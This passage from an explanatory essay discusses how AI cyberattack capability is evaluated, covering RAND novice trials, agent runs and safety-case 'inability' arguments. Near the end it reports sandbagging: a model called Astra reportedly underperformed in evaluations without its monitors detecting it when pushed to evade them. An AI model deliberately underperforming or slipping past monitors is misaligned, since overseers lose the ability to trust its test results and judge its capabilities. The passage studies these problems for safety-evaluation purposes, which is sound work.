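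The second study used newer models and ran them as agents instead of having them answer questions. Running the 2025 models as agents, or giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots, would show which change mattered more. Some evidence suggests that users can limit what the AI achieves. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams in security competitions drifted into handing whole tasks to the AI, and that novices' poor prompts led to errors and failures. The RAND agents succeeded with simple prompts, so a user's lack of skill may matter less with newer agents.

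Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This made the run easier than a fresh attempt, so its time and cost figures are too low.

The second RAND study shows that a lag between models' test scores and their real use can disappear within months. In the first study, models that did well on puzzles hardly helped people complete attacks, which seemed to support the common objection that real use lags behind benchmarks. But that lag may have been due more to how people used the models than to what the models could do. A developer that relied on the first study to predict what novices could do with AI would have been wrong even before RAND published it in May.

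The reply is still reasonable for defended networks, because the RAND challenges were passive systems with known weaknesses and nobody tried to stop the agents. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests should include active defenders. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone can't show.

Trials with people remain useful because many attackers will work alongside a model, but models can change faster than researchers can run a trial. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about the problems of such trials. The emerging solutions it describes include standard task libraries and versioned test infrastructure, which would make it easier to repeat a study when a new model appears.

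### Arguing that a model lacks the capability

For most earlier models, developers had to argue that the system was too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried to, the opposite of what OpenAI argued about Astra. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. It can form part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use.

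In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out how a developer could make this argument for cyberattacks. Most of them worked at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, or at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The developer first describes the easiest ways the model could cause unacceptable harm, specifying an attacker, a method and a target for each. In their example, the model helps a technical person without security training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure at the level of an apprentice security professional.

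The developer then chooses tasks, such as CTFs, to stand in for the real activity and sets the score that would indicate apprentice-level help. If the model stays below that score, the developer can argue that this route to harm is closed. The developer also needs evidence that the tasks resemble the real activity, that the threshold is right and that the testers measured the model's best performance.

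One zero-day exploit is enough to show that Astra can produce one, but failures show that it can't only if the testers tried hard enough. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep refining the prompts, scaffolds and additional training they use until further effort brings little gain. The tasks also have to be hard enough, because once a model passes a test, only failures on harder tests can support an argument that it lacks some greater capability. OpenAI has retired its internal CTFs and CVE-Bench because its models now do too well on them.

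When an argument needs several claims to be true, small doubts about each add up. A developer that is 95% confident in each of five claims can be only about 77% confident that all five are true if the claims are independent, and possibly as little as 75% if they are not. The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities in future versions.

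RAND's results show one way such an argument can fail. A developer could have cited the 2025 trial as evidence that chatbots gave novices little help. The template addresses this mistake by calling for separate tests of agents, which may achieve more than a person working with the model through a chat window.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. OpenAI has since found that Astra can underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it, at least when testers push it to evade them. This makes a low score from a model like Astra less convincing, but it doesn't weaken the Critical rating, because a model can't produce a working exploit by hiding an ability. Training the model on successful solutions can reveal some hidden ability, but a state may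 have better examples to train on than the developer does.

No set of tasks can cover a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For these attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could occur before anyone notices, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded, so it needs stronger evidence of inability before release.
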